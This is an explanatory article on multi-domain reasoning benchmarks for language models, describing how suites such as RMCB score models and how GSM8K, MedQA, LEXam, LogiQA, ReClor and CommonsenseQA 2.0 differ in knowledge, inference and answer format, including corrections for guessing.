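# Multi-domain reasoning benchmarks for language models: what mixing maths, medical, legal and commonsense questions can and cannot show

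## What a multi-domain suite is and how it produces a score

A multi-domain reasoning benchmark tests a language model on questions from several fields, such as school mathematics, medicine, law and common sense, and counts how many it gets right. A language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It answers a question one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A reasoning model is a language model trained further to write out a long chain of steps before answering. Reasoning is harder to define. *Rethinking Benchmark Comparability* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines it as the ability to reach a correct final decision through intermediate steps that depend logically on one another. By that definition, a model can write fluent prose and still fail because one step contradicts an earlier one.

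A question set is a published collection of questions with its own source, format and key of reference answers. Examples are GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, and MedQA, whose questions come from medical board exams. Each question is an item, and a model's accuracy on a set is the share of items it gets right. A suite is several question sets run and reported together. Researchers call both question sets and suites "benchmarks".

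There are plenty of benchmarks to build suites from: Zhang and colleagues counted 18 reasoning benchmarks for 2020 and 435 for 2025. Mixing domains is attractive because high accuracy on school maths alone might only mean that a model has practised school maths a lot, whereas high accuracy on law and medicine as well looks like evidence of something more general. How good that evidence is depends on how the suite gets from its questions to a score.

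### From one question to one number

A baker makes 12 trays of 8 rolls and sells 70 rolls. How many are left? This question is invented, but GSM8K contains many like it. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) describes its procedure in enough detail to follow such a question from start to finish. The paper's suite, the Reasoning Model Confidence estimation Benchmark (RMCB), includes GSM8K.

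First a script inserts the item into a prompt template, a fixed piece of text with a gap for the question. RMCB's template for GSM8K contains only the word "Question", the text of the item and the word "Answer". The MedQA template adds a list of answer choices, each labelled with a letter in brackets. For LEXam, a set of law-exam questions, Khanmohammadi and colleagues reused the long instructions written by the set's publishers. The multiple-choice version tells the model that it is an expert in the course, has it work through the facts, then the legal rule, then the elimination of wrong options, and prescribes the form of the final answer. The model therefore gets much more guidance on some items in a suite than on others.

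The model then writes its response. Khanmohammadi and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, to zero, so that a rerun should give the same text. They also capped each response at 4,096 tokens, roughly 3,000 English words. A reasoning model may use a fair part of that limit even on the baker question, for example by multiplying to get 96, subtracting to get 26, and then confirming 26 by another method.

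Extraction means finding the answer in the model's response. For a multiple-choice question, the answer is a letter. For the baker question, it is a number, which may be written as "26", "26 rolls" or "twenty-six" and may appear among several other numbers. Extracting the correct answer from GSM8K's answer key is easier, because each worked solution gives its final number after a marker that a script can find.

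Grading compares the extracted answer with the key. For multiple-choice items, RMCB uses string matching, where a program checks whether the two letters are the same. Open answers go to a model grader, a second language model that receives the question, the reference answer and the response and decides whether the answers agree. For the baker question, extraction and grading therefore happen in one step. Khanmohammadi and colleagues used GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, to grade the intermediate stages of each response as well as the final answer. The whole job cost about $746.

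Each item is scored 1 or 0, and accuracy on the set is the mean of these scores. The result depends on whether unusable responses count in the denominator. Khanmohammadi and colleagues drew 1,000 items from MedQA. Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, gave usable responses to 927 of them and got 720 right, an accuracy of 78%. The researchers discarded the other 73, as they did about 6.5% of all responses in the project, mostly because a response was empty or stuck in a loop. If those 73 count as wrong, the accuracy is 72%. On LEXam, they discarded 361 of the same model's 1,000 responses, and counting those as wrong lowers its accuracy from 46% to just under 30%. Both conventions are valid. Excluding failures suits a study of finished answers, while counting them as wrong is closer to what a user would experience.

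The last step is to combine the results across sets. One way is to pool all the questions and compute the share answered correctly, which for Qwen3-8B on RMCB's ten samples is 7,662 out of 9,227, or 83%. Another is to take the mean of the ten accuracies, which gives 82%. The two results are close because the samples are nearly the same size. Many papers report the separate accuracies side by side without combining them.

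An evaluation protocol is the set of decisions about which items to use, which prompt to give, how to query the model and how to score its answers. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the guidance of a network of nine countries and the European Union, recommends always scoring every model in a comparison the same way. But an evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do may have to adapt the prompt to that model, because a poorly suited prompt reveals little about its ability. There is no settled common protocol. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft guide that the US standards institute NIST opened for public comment until March 2026, described consistent practices as only beginning to emerge.

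### What people use a suite for

NAAIMES advises evaluators to decide why they are testing before they choose a test, and then to write down the measurement construct, the specific capability the test should measure. This matters for suites because the same table of accuracies can be used for different purposes.

The most familiar use of a multi-domain suite is ranking models. NIST ran 22 leading models on three question sets, GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite, although it did so to demonstrate a statistical technique. When strong models all score so high on a set that it no longer separates them, the set is saturated and contributes almost nothing to the ranking.

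A single set can also decide a ranking by average. *From Chains to Graphs* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared commercial and open models by their mean accuracy on five sets: LogiQA, AIW and AR-LSAT, which mostly test logic, plus MedQA and MathQA. OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 61.5% and the later GPT-5.1 averaged 59.1%, although GPT-5.1 scored higher on four of the five sets. The exception was MathQA, a set of maths word problems, where GPT-5.1 scored 39% and GPT-4o scored 81%. Newer models do not usually get worse at school arithmetic, so a mismatch between GPT-5.1's way of answering and the prompt or the answer-matching rule seems a likelier cause, though the table alone cannot confirm this. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest accuracy on each of the three logic sets but received no average, because policy restrictions kept its medical results out of the table.

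Chen and colleagues produced that ranking as a by-product of testing whether a training recipe helps across domains, which is the other common reason to run a suite. They trained Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, to lay out its reasoning as a graph of linked steps, using about 10,000 examples they built from LogiQA alone. Accuracy on MedQA rose from 64% to 79% and on MathQA from 38% to 67%. If training on logic puzzles improves medicine and maths, that would support the idea of a shared skill. But accuracy on LogiQA itself rose by only about 6 points, the smallest gain or close to it, so the training may have taught something other than logic. Perhaps the model just learned to end on one clearly marked answer, which would help wherever the original model had answered in a form that the grader missed.

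*One Model, Many Minds* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports smaller effects. The method leaves the language model unchanged and adds a small trained module that shifts its internal activity towards a blend of roles, such as mathematician or doctor, that depends on the question. Across five sets, the mean accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 65.9% to 69.3%, with gains ranging from 1.4 points on MMLU, a general-knowledge set, to 6.6 points on MATH, a set of competition problems. Differences in difficulty between sets matter less here than when a suite is used to rank models, because the comparison is between two versions of one model on the same set. The choice of sets still matters, since a different five could have given a different average gain.

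### RMCB as a working example

A suite can also supply data for building other tools. RMCB was created to help build confidence estimators, which are small programs that take a model's response, or the model's internal states as it wrote the response, and return the probability that the final answer is correct. In a hospital or a law office, a dependable estimator would let people check only the doubtful answers. Training one requires many responses labelled right or wrong, and running several models over a suite is a convenient way to produce them.

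RMCB has two pools of items. For the training pool, Khanmohammadi and colleagues drew 1,000 items from each of ten datasets, using a fixed random seed so that others can reproduce the draw. The test pool comes from six other datasets in the same broad domains, most of them used at close to full size, so that an estimator is tested on questions unlike those it was trained on.

| Domain | Training pool (1,000 items from each set) | Test pool (number of items) |
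|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | GSM8K | MATH (5,000) |
| Finance | TAT-QA | FinQA (1,138) |
| Medicine | MedQA | MedMCQA (6,150) |
| Law | LEXam | LegalBench, 15 of its 162 tasks (21,167) |
| General | ARC, CommonsenseQA 2.0, LogiQA, OpenBookQA, QuaRTz, ReClor | MMLU-Pro (11,987), BIG-Bench Hard (6,509) |
| Total | 10,000 | 51,951 |

Six open-weight reasoning models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, answered both pools. From smallest to largest, they are Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-flash-reasoning (3.85 billion parameters), Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, Mistral's Magistral-Small, LG's EXAONE-Deep-32B and Alibaba's QwQ-32B (32.8 billion). After the exclusions, 347,496 responses remained.

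The balanced pool was meant for training estimators, and an appendix lists each model's accuracy on each set as a record of the labels. That record is also unusually useful for studying suites, because one team tested six models on equal samples from ten sets and reported the number of right and wrong answers for every combination. The models are small and date from 2025, so their accuracies are poor evidence of what the best systems can do now. Some of the items, including those from ARC and OpenBookQA, come from the portion of a set that its publishers released for training, which raises the chance of contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data.

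### Object, setting and evaluation

Zhang and colleagues propose analysing a score by asking what capability the test targets (the object), under what conditions the model has to show it (the setting), and what counts as success (the evaluation). Objects range from symbolic and mathematical reasoning to reasoning over knowledge and planning actions. The setting covers where the items came from, the answer format, any access to outside sources or tools, and limits on length or computation. The evaluation covers whether the score is based on the final answer, the steps or a whole sequence of actions, and which matching rule is used.

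Under this scheme, RMCB's average over ten sets combines tests that differ in object, evaluation and parts of the setting. The object ranges from short chains of arithmetic in GSM8K to clinical knowledge in MedQA. In every set, each model gets one prompt, writes one response and has the same token limit, but the templates and answer formats differ. Some items are graded by string matching and others by a model.

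Zhang and colleagues conclude that two scores are not comparable just because they come from a benchmark with the same name, and published figures for Qwen3-8B support this. In RMCB, the model has an accuracy of 78% on MedQA and 97% on GSM8K. Zeng and colleagues, who used the same unmodified model as their baseline, report 59% and 89%. The responses that RMCB excluded can account for at most 6 of the 18 or so points of difference on MedQA. The rest must come from other differences in the procedure. Zeng and colleagues had a language model judge the answers, and the two teams may have used different samples of items. They may also have run Qwen3-8B in different modes, since it can either reason at length or answer directly.

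A report that a model scores 78% on MedQA is therefore incomplete unless it explains how the score was produced. A suite average combines ten such scores into one figure. What does that figure show about the model, and does it show anything about reasoning in general?

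## The question sets and what each asks of a model

Six of the ten question sets behind RMCB's average are GSM8K, MedQA, LEXam, LogiQA, ReClor and CommonsenseQA 2.0. Some contain questions written by paid contractors, some reuse questions from existing exams, and one was built through an online game. As a result, a right answer can depend on arithmetic in one set, Swiss case law in another and careful reading in a third.

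### School arithmetic: GSM8K

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced OpenAI's GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 English word problems, with 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. Each problem takes two to eight steps of addition, subtraction, multiplication or division to solve. Later papers describe the set slightly differently. For example, *TinyGSM* (2023), a study of small models, gives 8,800 problems and up to 11 steps.

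Freelance contractors wrote the first thousand problems with worked solutions, and Surge AI, a data-labelling company, helped to collect the rest. Writers could use or adapt draft questions generated by GPT-3. Cobbe and colleagues told them not to reuse a template, and ran a similarity check to catch those who did. Other workers then solved every problem, and the team fixed or discarded those where the new answer disagreed with the original. A second check on a smaller sample still found disagreement on 1.7% of problems, which Cobbe and colleagues take as the share with a serious error or ambiguity.

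In one problem, a kennel has three German Shepherds, which each eat 5 kg of food a day, and two bulldogs, which each eat 3 kg. The task is to find how much food the dogs need in a week. The Shepherds eat 15 kg a day and the bulldogs 6 kg, which makes 21 kg a day and 147 kg a week. A 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 trained on GSM8K answered 56. Its arithmetic was correct, but it set up the problem wrongly, multiplying each breed's daily ration by seven and adding the results without accounting for the number of dogs.

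The model must produce the number itself rather than choose from options. It needs little outside knowledge beyond facts such as the number of days in a week or eggs in a dozen. Cobbe and colleagues expected a bright middle-school pupil to be able to solve every problem.

### Medical board exams: MedQA

*What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) introduced MedQA, which has three sets of questions from the medical board exams of the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. The questions come from real exams and mock tests that were publicly available online. The US set has 12,723 questions in English, the mainland set has 34,251 in simplified Chinese, and the Taiwanese set has 14,123 in traditional Chinese. A random tenth of each set is used for testing.

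A typical US question describes a patient, such as a 57-year-old man who has had two months of weakness on his right side. His forearm muscles have wasted and the reflexes there are weak, but his right leg is stiff and shows an abnormal reflex. Some of his relatives have had muscle or joint problems. The task is to choose the finding most likely to be associated with his condition. The combination of wasting and stiffness points to amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease of the nerve cells that control muscles. His family history suggests the inherited form, which mutations in a gene called SOD1 can cause. A solver needs both to recognise ALS and to know its link to SOD1.

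The mainland Chinese and Taiwanese exams contain far fewer multi-step case questions than the US exam. Jin and colleagues sampled 100 random questions from each exam and separated those that need a single piece of knowledge, such as a symptom of schizophrenia, from those that describe a case and need several steps. Single-fact questions made up 2% of the US sample, 75% of the mainland sample and 69% of the Taiwanese sample.

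The best methods that Jin and colleagues tried on MedQA in 2020 got 70.1% on the mainland Chinese questions, 42.0% on the Taiwanese ones and 36.7% on the US ones, where guessing would get 25%. Part of that spread may come from the procedure, because the team used different models and textbooks for the mainland questions and machine-translated the Taiwanese ones into English. Still, a MedQA score is hard to interpret without knowing which exam the questions came from. *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical tests, uses only the US questions.

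The number of options can vary too. For the US and mainland questions, Jin and colleagues deleted one wrong option at random to comply with fair-use rules, leaving four per question, though their paper still shows the ALS question with five. Keeping all five makes the test slightly harder, partly because a guess succeeds less often and partly because the random deletion removes the most tempting wrong answer from one question in four.

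A larger difference between the original test and its current use is that Jin and colleagues designed MedQA as an open-book exam. They supplied 18 English and 33 Chinese medical textbooks, which a program had to search for useful passages before choosing an answer. Medical experts who checked 100 questions from each exam found enough in the books to answer 88% of the US questions, all of the mainland Chinese ones and 87% of the Taiwanese ones. RMCB's MedQA prompt gives the question and options without textbook passages, so the model has to rely on what it learned in training.

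### Law exams: LEXam

*LEXAM* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) draws on 340 exams that a single law faculty, at the University of Zurich, set for 116 courses between 2016 and 2023. These contained 3,628 questions: 2,867 open, 398 multiple-choice and 363 true/false. The current version has 7,537 items, of which 2,841 are open and 4,696 are multiple-choice. Almost all the open questions are originals, but most of the multiple-choice items are new combinations of old material.

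Each multiple-choice question in the original exams has a stem, which describes a situation, and several statements about it. Three of the researchers separated the stems from the statements by hand. The team then made new items by drawing two to five statements at random for a stem and asking which of them are correct. Each answer option is one possible combination. With *n* statements there are 2ⁿ combinations, including the one in which no statement is correct, so two statements allow at most 4 options and five allow up to 32. Each item offers the right combination and 3, 7, 15 or 31 wrong ones chosen at random, as far as the number of statements allows. The team turned the true/false questions into the same format, grouping those that shared a stem and, where there was no stem, those from the same area of law.

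An invented example has a stem about a tenant who has stopped paying rent, with three statements, of which the first and third are correct. The right option is "i and iii", and the wrong ones include "i only", "ii and iii" and "none". A student who is sure of two statements but not the third still has two options left, and gets no credit for what she knows if she picks the wrong one.

In this way 761 exam questions became 4,696 items, about six per question. Zurich's students never answered them in this form. Many items share statements, so a model that gets one rule of Swiss tax law wrong will probably miss several items. An earlier version of the paper counted a total of 4,886 items, which implies only 2,045 multiple-choice items if the number of open questions was the same. Studies from different dates may therefore have used different sets of items.

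The open questions call for an essay or a short legal analysis. The average question in the test portion is 174 words long, and the professor's reference answer averages 247. One question involves a contract between A and B, who live in Switzerland, and C, who lives in France. The contract sends disputes either to arbitration in Switzerland or to the French courts. The task is to decide whether Switzerland's Private International Law Act determines the clause's validity if B starts arbitration against A. The relevant chapter of the act applies only if at least one party lived outside Switzerland when the parties made the agreement. C did, but the Swiss Federal Supreme Court counts only the parties to the proceedings, and A and B both live in Switzerland. The act therefore does not apply, although the court's view is disputed, according to the reference answer. Fan and colleagues print a model's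 response that never mentions where the parties live and concludes that the act does apply, a mistake that a good general lawyer from another country could also make.

The share of LEXam questions about Swiss law depends on the language and the answer format. The English and German items come from different exams and are not translations of each other. Among the 2,541 open questions in the test portion, about 75% of the German ones concern Swiss law, but only 9 of the 436 English ones do. Most of the English open questions come from courses on international or foreign law, and about a fifth from a course on US business law. Of the multiple-choice items, 91.5% concern Swiss law and 37% are in English, so at least three-quarters of the English ones must be about Swiss law. Khanmohammadi and colleagues used only LEXam's English items in RMCB, which means that few of the open questions available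 to them tested Swiss law, while most of the multiple-choice questions did.

### Logic from aptitude tests: LogiQA and ReClor

In LogiQA and ReClor, nearly everything a solver needs is in the passage. For *LogiQA*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2020) started with 13,918 questions from the official website of China's National Civil Servants Examination, which tests candidates for government jobs. They removed duplicates, questions without exactly four options, and questions that relied on images, tables, underlining or heavy mathematics, which left 8,678. Five professional English speakers translated these, and three proofreaders sent back any translation they were unhappy with. The team also published the Chinese version. *Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists a later version with 15,937 entries in Chinese and English and cites a 2023 paper for it.

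One LogiQA question is about a factory with several dormitories and workshops, but knowing about factories does not help answer it. In the passage, nobody who lives in dormitory A is a textile worker, and the conclusion is that some people in workshop B do not live in dormitory A. The model has to identify the missing premise that would make the argument valid, which is that some textile workers work in workshop B, since those workers cannot live in dormitory A.

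All the reasoning in LogiQA is deductive, which means that true premises guarantee a true conclusion. Liu and colleagues sorted the 867 test questions into five kinds:

| Kind of deduction | Typical wording | Share of test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Categorical | "all", "some", "no" | 30.8% |
| Sufficient condition | "if P, then Q" | 27.6% |
| Necessary condition | "P only if Q" | 24.7% |
| Conjunctive | "both P and Q" | 21.3% |
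| Disjunctive | "either P or Q" | 18.5% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one question can combine several kinds.

Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2020) gathered ReClor's 6,138 questions from websites and books. About 91% are from real papers of the GMAT and the LSAT, the admission tests for business and law schools, and the rest are from practice papers. The original questions had five options. As with MedQA, the researchers deleted one wrong option at random for copyright reasons and shuffled the remaining four.

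One ReClor question concerns places where the law lets drivers choose when to use their headlights. Drivers there who always use them have fewer collisions than drivers who use them only in poor visibility, yet making headlights compulsory does not reduce the number of collisions. The best of the four explanations offered is that only very careful drivers use headlights when they don't have to. If so, their careful driving prevents the collisions, and a headlight law does not make anyone more careful. The passage does not logically imply this answer, so a solver has to compare the options and see which one removes the conflict.

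Yu and colleagues divided ReClor's test questions into 17 types. The most common are finding the flaw in an argument (11.7%), finding an assumption it needs (11.4%) and finding what would weaken it (11.3%). Only 4.6% are about what follows from a set of premises. So although researchers describe both ReClor and LogiQA as tests of "logical reasoning", ReClor mostly tests the criticism of arguments, while LogiQA mostly tests deduction.

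LogiQA and ReClor overlap in the reasoning they test. In a LogiQA question, Hank promises to go climbing if it doesn't rain. It drizzles, Jimmy concludes that Hank will stay at home, and Hank goes climbing anyway. Jimmy's reasoning is wrong because the promise covered only dry weather. In a ReClor question, someone argues that if the purpose of laws is to make people happy, we have a basis for criticising them, and infers that if this is not their purpose, we have no basis. Both people infer "if not A, then not B" from "if A, then B". A model that has learned to spot this mistake could use that skill in both sets.

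#### ReClor's easy and hard questions

The wording of ReClor's answer options can hint at which one is right. In the training set, right options are slightly longer than wrong ones on average, and certain words appear in them more often than chance would predict. To measure how many questions a model could answer from such clues alone, Yu and colleagues trained five language models of the time, including GPT-2 and BERT, to choose among the four options without seeing the passage or the question. These models got 42% to 43% of the test questions right.

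To separate lucky guesses from real clues, Yu and colleagues trained each model four times with different random seeds and kept only the questions it got right all four times. Random guessing would get about 4 of the 1,000 test questions right every time (a probability of (1/4)⁴, or 0.39%), but each model got between 200 and 245. Yu and colleagues labelled the 440 questions that at least one of the five models got right all four times as easy, and the other 560 as hard.

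"Easy" here means that the options give away the answer, and people may not find such questions easier. Ten graduate students, who answered ten questions each, got 57% on the easy questions and 67% on the hard ones, though with only 100 questions that gap could be luck. RoBERTa-large, one of the strongest models, got 75.5% on the easy questions and 40% on the hard ones, even when it could see the passage. Yu and colleagues concluded that models were good at exploiting clues in the options and poor at logic. However, the split exaggerates the contrast, because they made the hard group by removing the questions that models of this kind find easiest. The easy and hard labels are a fairer test of a newer model, because its own results did not affect them. Only the 1,000 test questions have these labels, so a suite that draws on ReClor's training questions cannot use them.

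### A game of common sense: CommonsenseQA 2.0

CommonsenseQA 2.0 has 14,343 short English questions and statements, each answered yes or no. Talmor, Yoran and colleagues (2022), in *CommonsenseQA 2.0*, collected them through a game in which people tried to fool a language model. A player saw a topic, such as "playing card", and a phrase, such as "is capable of", and wrote a question or statement. One player wrote that a playing card can cut soft cheese, which is true. The model answered immediately. If it was wrong, the player earned five points, plus four for using the topic and four for using the phrase.

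The researchers retrained the model five times on the questions they had collected so far, because players might otherwise have found one weakness and used it repeatedly. The retraining made the questions harder for other models too. The accuracy of the strongest models that Talmor and colleagues tested fell from 74% to 66% on questions that players wrote later in the project. Players still lost more often than they won. In an average session, a player wrote about 32 questions and the model got 12 of them wrong.

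Other players checked the answers, and a small statistical model combined their verdicts to settle the answer key. The researchers kept about one in ten of the 144,682 questions. They also searched the web for each question and dropped those that closely matched a line in the search results, because some players had been looking up obscure facts. The set partly reflects who was playing, since 55 people wrote more than 85% of the final questions. The answer key is also less reliable than that of GSM8K. In a sample that the researchers labelled themselves, 92% of the questions that passed the statistical check had the right label, although they then took further steps to improve quality. Players who answered questions they had not seen before agreed with the key 90% of the time individually and 94% by majority vote.

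Talmor and colleagues noted the skills a person might use to answer each of 110 questions. About a quarter of the questions depended on an obscure fact, such as whether Washington DC is further south than Washington State. Another quarter depended on knowing what an object can do, and nearly as many on the meaning of words like "always" or "most". Much of the rest involved comparisons of size, physical intuition, cause and effect, or the order of events. "Common sense" is a broad category here, and one sample question is about whether electrons are smaller than mesons, which are subatomic particles that most people have never heard of.

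A right answer to a single yes/no question is weak evidence that a model knows the underlying fact. To test this, Talmor and colleagues took 60 questions and wrote several close variants of each, for example asking whether a bird has wings, has three wings or has only one. UNICORN-11B, the best model in their study, got 69% of these questions right, but it got every question in a group right only 18% of the time. This is only slightly more consistent than a model that answered each question independently with 69% accuracy, which would get about 12% of groups entirely right, given an average of five or six questions per group.

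### Domain, reasoning type and required knowledge

The six sets differ in what a solver must already know, in what he must work out, and in how he has to answer.

| Question set | Knowledge needed beyond the text | Inference needed | Answer format | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | A few everyday facts, such as days in a week | Two to eight steps of arithmetic | A number | English |
| MedQA | Medicine, at the level of a board exam | US exam: from symptoms to diagnosis, often with a further step. Chinese-language exams: mostly recall | Four options, originally five in some exams | English, simplified Chinese or traditional Chinese |
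| LEXam | Law, largely Swiss | Finding the legal issue, then the rule, then applying it | Free text, or 4 to 32 options | German or English |
| LogiQA | Almost none | Deduction from stated premises | Four options | Chinese, with an English translation |
| ReClor | Almost none | Judging arguments and explanations | Four options | English |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | Everyday facts, some of them obscure | Usually one short step | Yes or no | English |

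The entries for knowledge and inference are judgements, but some of them can be checked by experiment. If a question depends on some ingredient, a model should do better when given it and worse without it. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a GPT-3 model with 6 billion parameters to give only the final answer to GSM8K problems, its accuracy was 5.2%, compared with 20.6% when it wrote out the steps. For ReClor, Yu and colleagues gave RoBERTa-large the options alone, then added the question, then the passage, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 46% to 56%. The passage helped much more than the question, as one would expect when so many questions have nearly the same wording ("which of the following, if true, most weakens the argument?").

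Talmor and colleagues similarly tested the effect of added knowledge by giving UNICORN-11B five search results with each question. Its accuracy rose from 61% to 83% on questions about obscure facts, but only from 63% to 65% on comparisons of size. Search could supply the facts the model lacked for the first kind of question. These experiments used models from 2019 to 2022. A current model has probably learned many more of the facts in training, so the same search results might help it less.

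It is useful to separate a question's domain, reasoning type and required knowledge, which people often confuse. The domain is the field the question comes from, such as medicine or law. The reasoning type is the form of the step from the available information to the answer, such as deduction or inference to the most likely explanation. The required knowledge is whatever a solver needs that the text does not provide. Two questions can share one label and differ in the others. Naming a symptom of schizophrenia and tracing a man's weakness to SOD1 are both medicine, but the first takes recall and the second a chain of inferences. Diagnosis in MedQA and ReClor's headlight question both involve finding the explanation that best fits the evidence, but only the diagnosis requires years of medical study. The arbitration question in LEXam and the dormitory question in LogiQA both involve applying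 a general rule to particular people, but the LogiQA passage states the rule, while in LEXam the solver has to know it.

The word "legal" is especially ambiguous. People take the LSAT before law school, so its questions cannot assume any knowledge of the law. ReClor includes LSAT questions about traffic laws and the purpose of legislation, and a suite that sorted items by topic might well classify them as legal. A strong score on them would be no reason to trust the model's knowledge of an area of law such as Swiss arbitration.

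RMCB's domain labels blur the difference between fields and types of reasoning. Khanmohammadi and colleagues say each set's domain indicates "the primary reasoning type assessed", but "medical" is a field, and MedQA contains more than one type of reasoning. "General" is a catch-all for the remaining sets, such as LogiQA, which needs deduction and almost no facts, and OpenBookQA, a set of science questions that Jin and colleagues describe as needing only elementary or middle-school knowledge.

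The labels "mathematical" and "medical" don't explain why a model might do well on GSM8K and badly on MedQA. It may not know enough medicine, or it may know the medicine and be poor at diagnosis. More medical text in training might fix the first problem and do nothing for the second. The labels don't explain gains from training either. If practice on LogiQA raised a model's MedQA accuracy, the model might have become better at reasoning from a patient's symptoms, but LogiQA's logic questions could not have taught it which gene is associated with ALS.

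To tell the two explanations apart, an evaluator needs question sets that differ in only one respect. MedQA comes close to providing such a pair, since its mainland Chinese and US questions both cover medicine, but the Chinese questions mostly test recall and the US questions mostly test reasoning from a case. However, the two sets also differ in language, textbooks and exam board. A cleaner comparison would use one exam, sort its questions by whether they need one fact or several steps, and report accuracy for each group.

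## Answer format: options, guessing and free answers

Random guessing gets about half of CommonsenseQA 2.0's yes/no questions right, a quarter of MedQA's four-option questions and almost none of GSM8K's. The accuracy expected from random guessing is called the chance level, which is 1/*k* for a question with *k* equally likely options. If the number of options varies within a question set, the chance level is the mean of 1/*k* over its questions, as in *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026). Random guessing would average 25% across GSM8K, MedQA, LogiQA, ReClor and CommonsenseQA 2.0.

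### Correcting for guessing

Chance-corrected accuracy puts guessing at 0 and a perfect score at 1. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share *s* of the questions and picks at random on the rest. One guess in *k* succeeds, so its accuracy is *A* = *s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*. Solving for *s* gives

*s* = (*A* − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*).

*Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) uses the same formula in the form (*kA* − 1)/(*k* − 1), where *A* is accuracy and *k* is the number of options. An accuracy of 70% becomes 0.60 with four options and 0.40 with two. Qwen3-8B's 78% on MedQA in RMCB becomes 0.71. Its 97% on GSM8K stays at 0.97, because guessing a free numerical answer almost never works.

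The derivation relies on two assumptions. When a model cannot identify the right answer, it must also be unable to rule out any wrong ones, and it must be equally likely to pick each option. ReClor breaks the second assumption because the wording of its options hints at the right one. Models that Yu and colleagues trained on the options alone still score about 0.23 after the correction. By contrast, a model that picks an attractive wrong option every time scores below chance, so its corrected accuracy is negative.

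### The same law questions with 4, 8, 16 and 32 options

If guessing were the only difference between formats, a model's accuracy, corrected for guessing, would not depend on the number of options. LEXam, where each option is a combination of statements, allows a direct test. Fan and colleagues took the 385 items with five statements, all on Swiss law, and offered each one with 4, 8, 16 and 32 options, keeping the stem, the statements and their order the same. The 32-option version lists every possible combination, and the 4-option version lists the right one and three of the 31 wrong ones, drawn at random.

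The table gives each model's accuracy in per cent, with the chance-corrected accuracy in brackets.

| Model | 4 options | 8 options | 16 options | 32 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.6 (0.58) | 51.6 (0.45) | 45.2 (0.42) | 35.6 (0.34) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60.9 (0.48) | 48.6 (0.41) | 40.4 (0.36) | 33.0 (0.31) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 58.6 (0.45) | 36.1 (0.27) | 28.9 (0.24) | 16.0 (0.13) |
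| GPT-4.1 | 58.0 (0.44) | 42.3 (0.34) | 33.2 (0.29) | 26.3 (0.24) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.5 (0.43) | 44.1 (0.36) | 36.9 (0.33) | 24.9 (0.23) |
| GPT-4o | 53.7 (0.38) | 36.4 (0.27) | 22.6 (0.17) | 21.8 (0.19) |
| o3-mini | 50.0 (0.33) | 33.5 (0.24) | 24.5 (0.19) | 17.0 (0.14) |

Corrected for blind guessing, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy is (0.686 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.58 at 4 options and (0.356 − 0.031)/0.969 = 0.34 at 32 options. Its raw accuracy fell by 33 points and its corrected accuracy by about 25, so blind guessing explains only a small part of the fall. The standard errors are about 2 to 2.5 points, and only GPT-4o's change from 16 to 32 options is small enough to be noise.

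The correction fails mainly because of partial knowledge. A student who is sure of four of the five statements and has no idea about the fifth can rule out every wrong combination but one. With 4 options, that combination is listed 3 times in 31, and she has to guess between it and the right answer. Otherwise she can eliminate every wrong option, so she gets about 95% of such questions right. With 8 options she gets 89%, with 16 she gets 76%, and with all 32 she always has to guess and gets 50%. Her corrected scores are 0.94, 0.87, 0.74 and 0.48, although she knows the same law throughout.

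A short list also helps a solver who makes a mistake. If she misjudges one statement, the combination she arrives at is probably missing from a list of 4, so she knows to think again. A list of 32 always contains it. Longer lists also contain more near misses, meaning options that are wrong about just one statement. Five of the 31 wrong combinations are near misses, so a 4-option item has only about a 42% chance of containing any, while a 32-option item contains all five.

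The 32-option score is also distorted, because it gives no credit for judging four of the five statements correctly. If Gemini 2.5 Pro judged each statement independently and with equal accuracy, its score of 35.6% would mean that it judged about 81% of the statements correctly. Which figure is more useful depends on whether one wrong statement would spoil the whole answer in practice.

The number of options also changes which model looks better. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 score almost the same with 4 options (58.6% and 58.0%), but with 32 options they score 16.0% and 26.3%, and DeepSeek-V3 drops from third place to last. Correcting for guessing doesn't remove this effect, because it leaves the order of the models unchanged at any given number of options. DeepSeek-V3 may have relied more on eliminating options and less on judging every statement, though accuracies alone can't show how a model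 chose.

The fall also varied by subject. Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from 75.2% to 49.6% on interdisciplinary questions and from 55.2% to 12.4% on public law. Fan and colleagues report that models do better in English than in German, and that the gap widens as options are added. But Gemini's English scores are identical to its interdisciplinary scores, and both groups make up the same share of the 385 questions, roughly the share that comes from an introductory course on Swiss law. The English questions therefore seem to come from that course, which may be easier than the others.

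A LEXam score is hard to interpret without knowing the number of answer options. Fan and colleagues measured 24.8% accuracy for Qwen3-8B on LEXam's 16-option questions, while the same model's accuracy on RMCB's LEXam sample is 46%. The number of options is only one possible reason for the gap, because RMCB also uses only English items and leaves out unusable responses.

### Turning free answers into options

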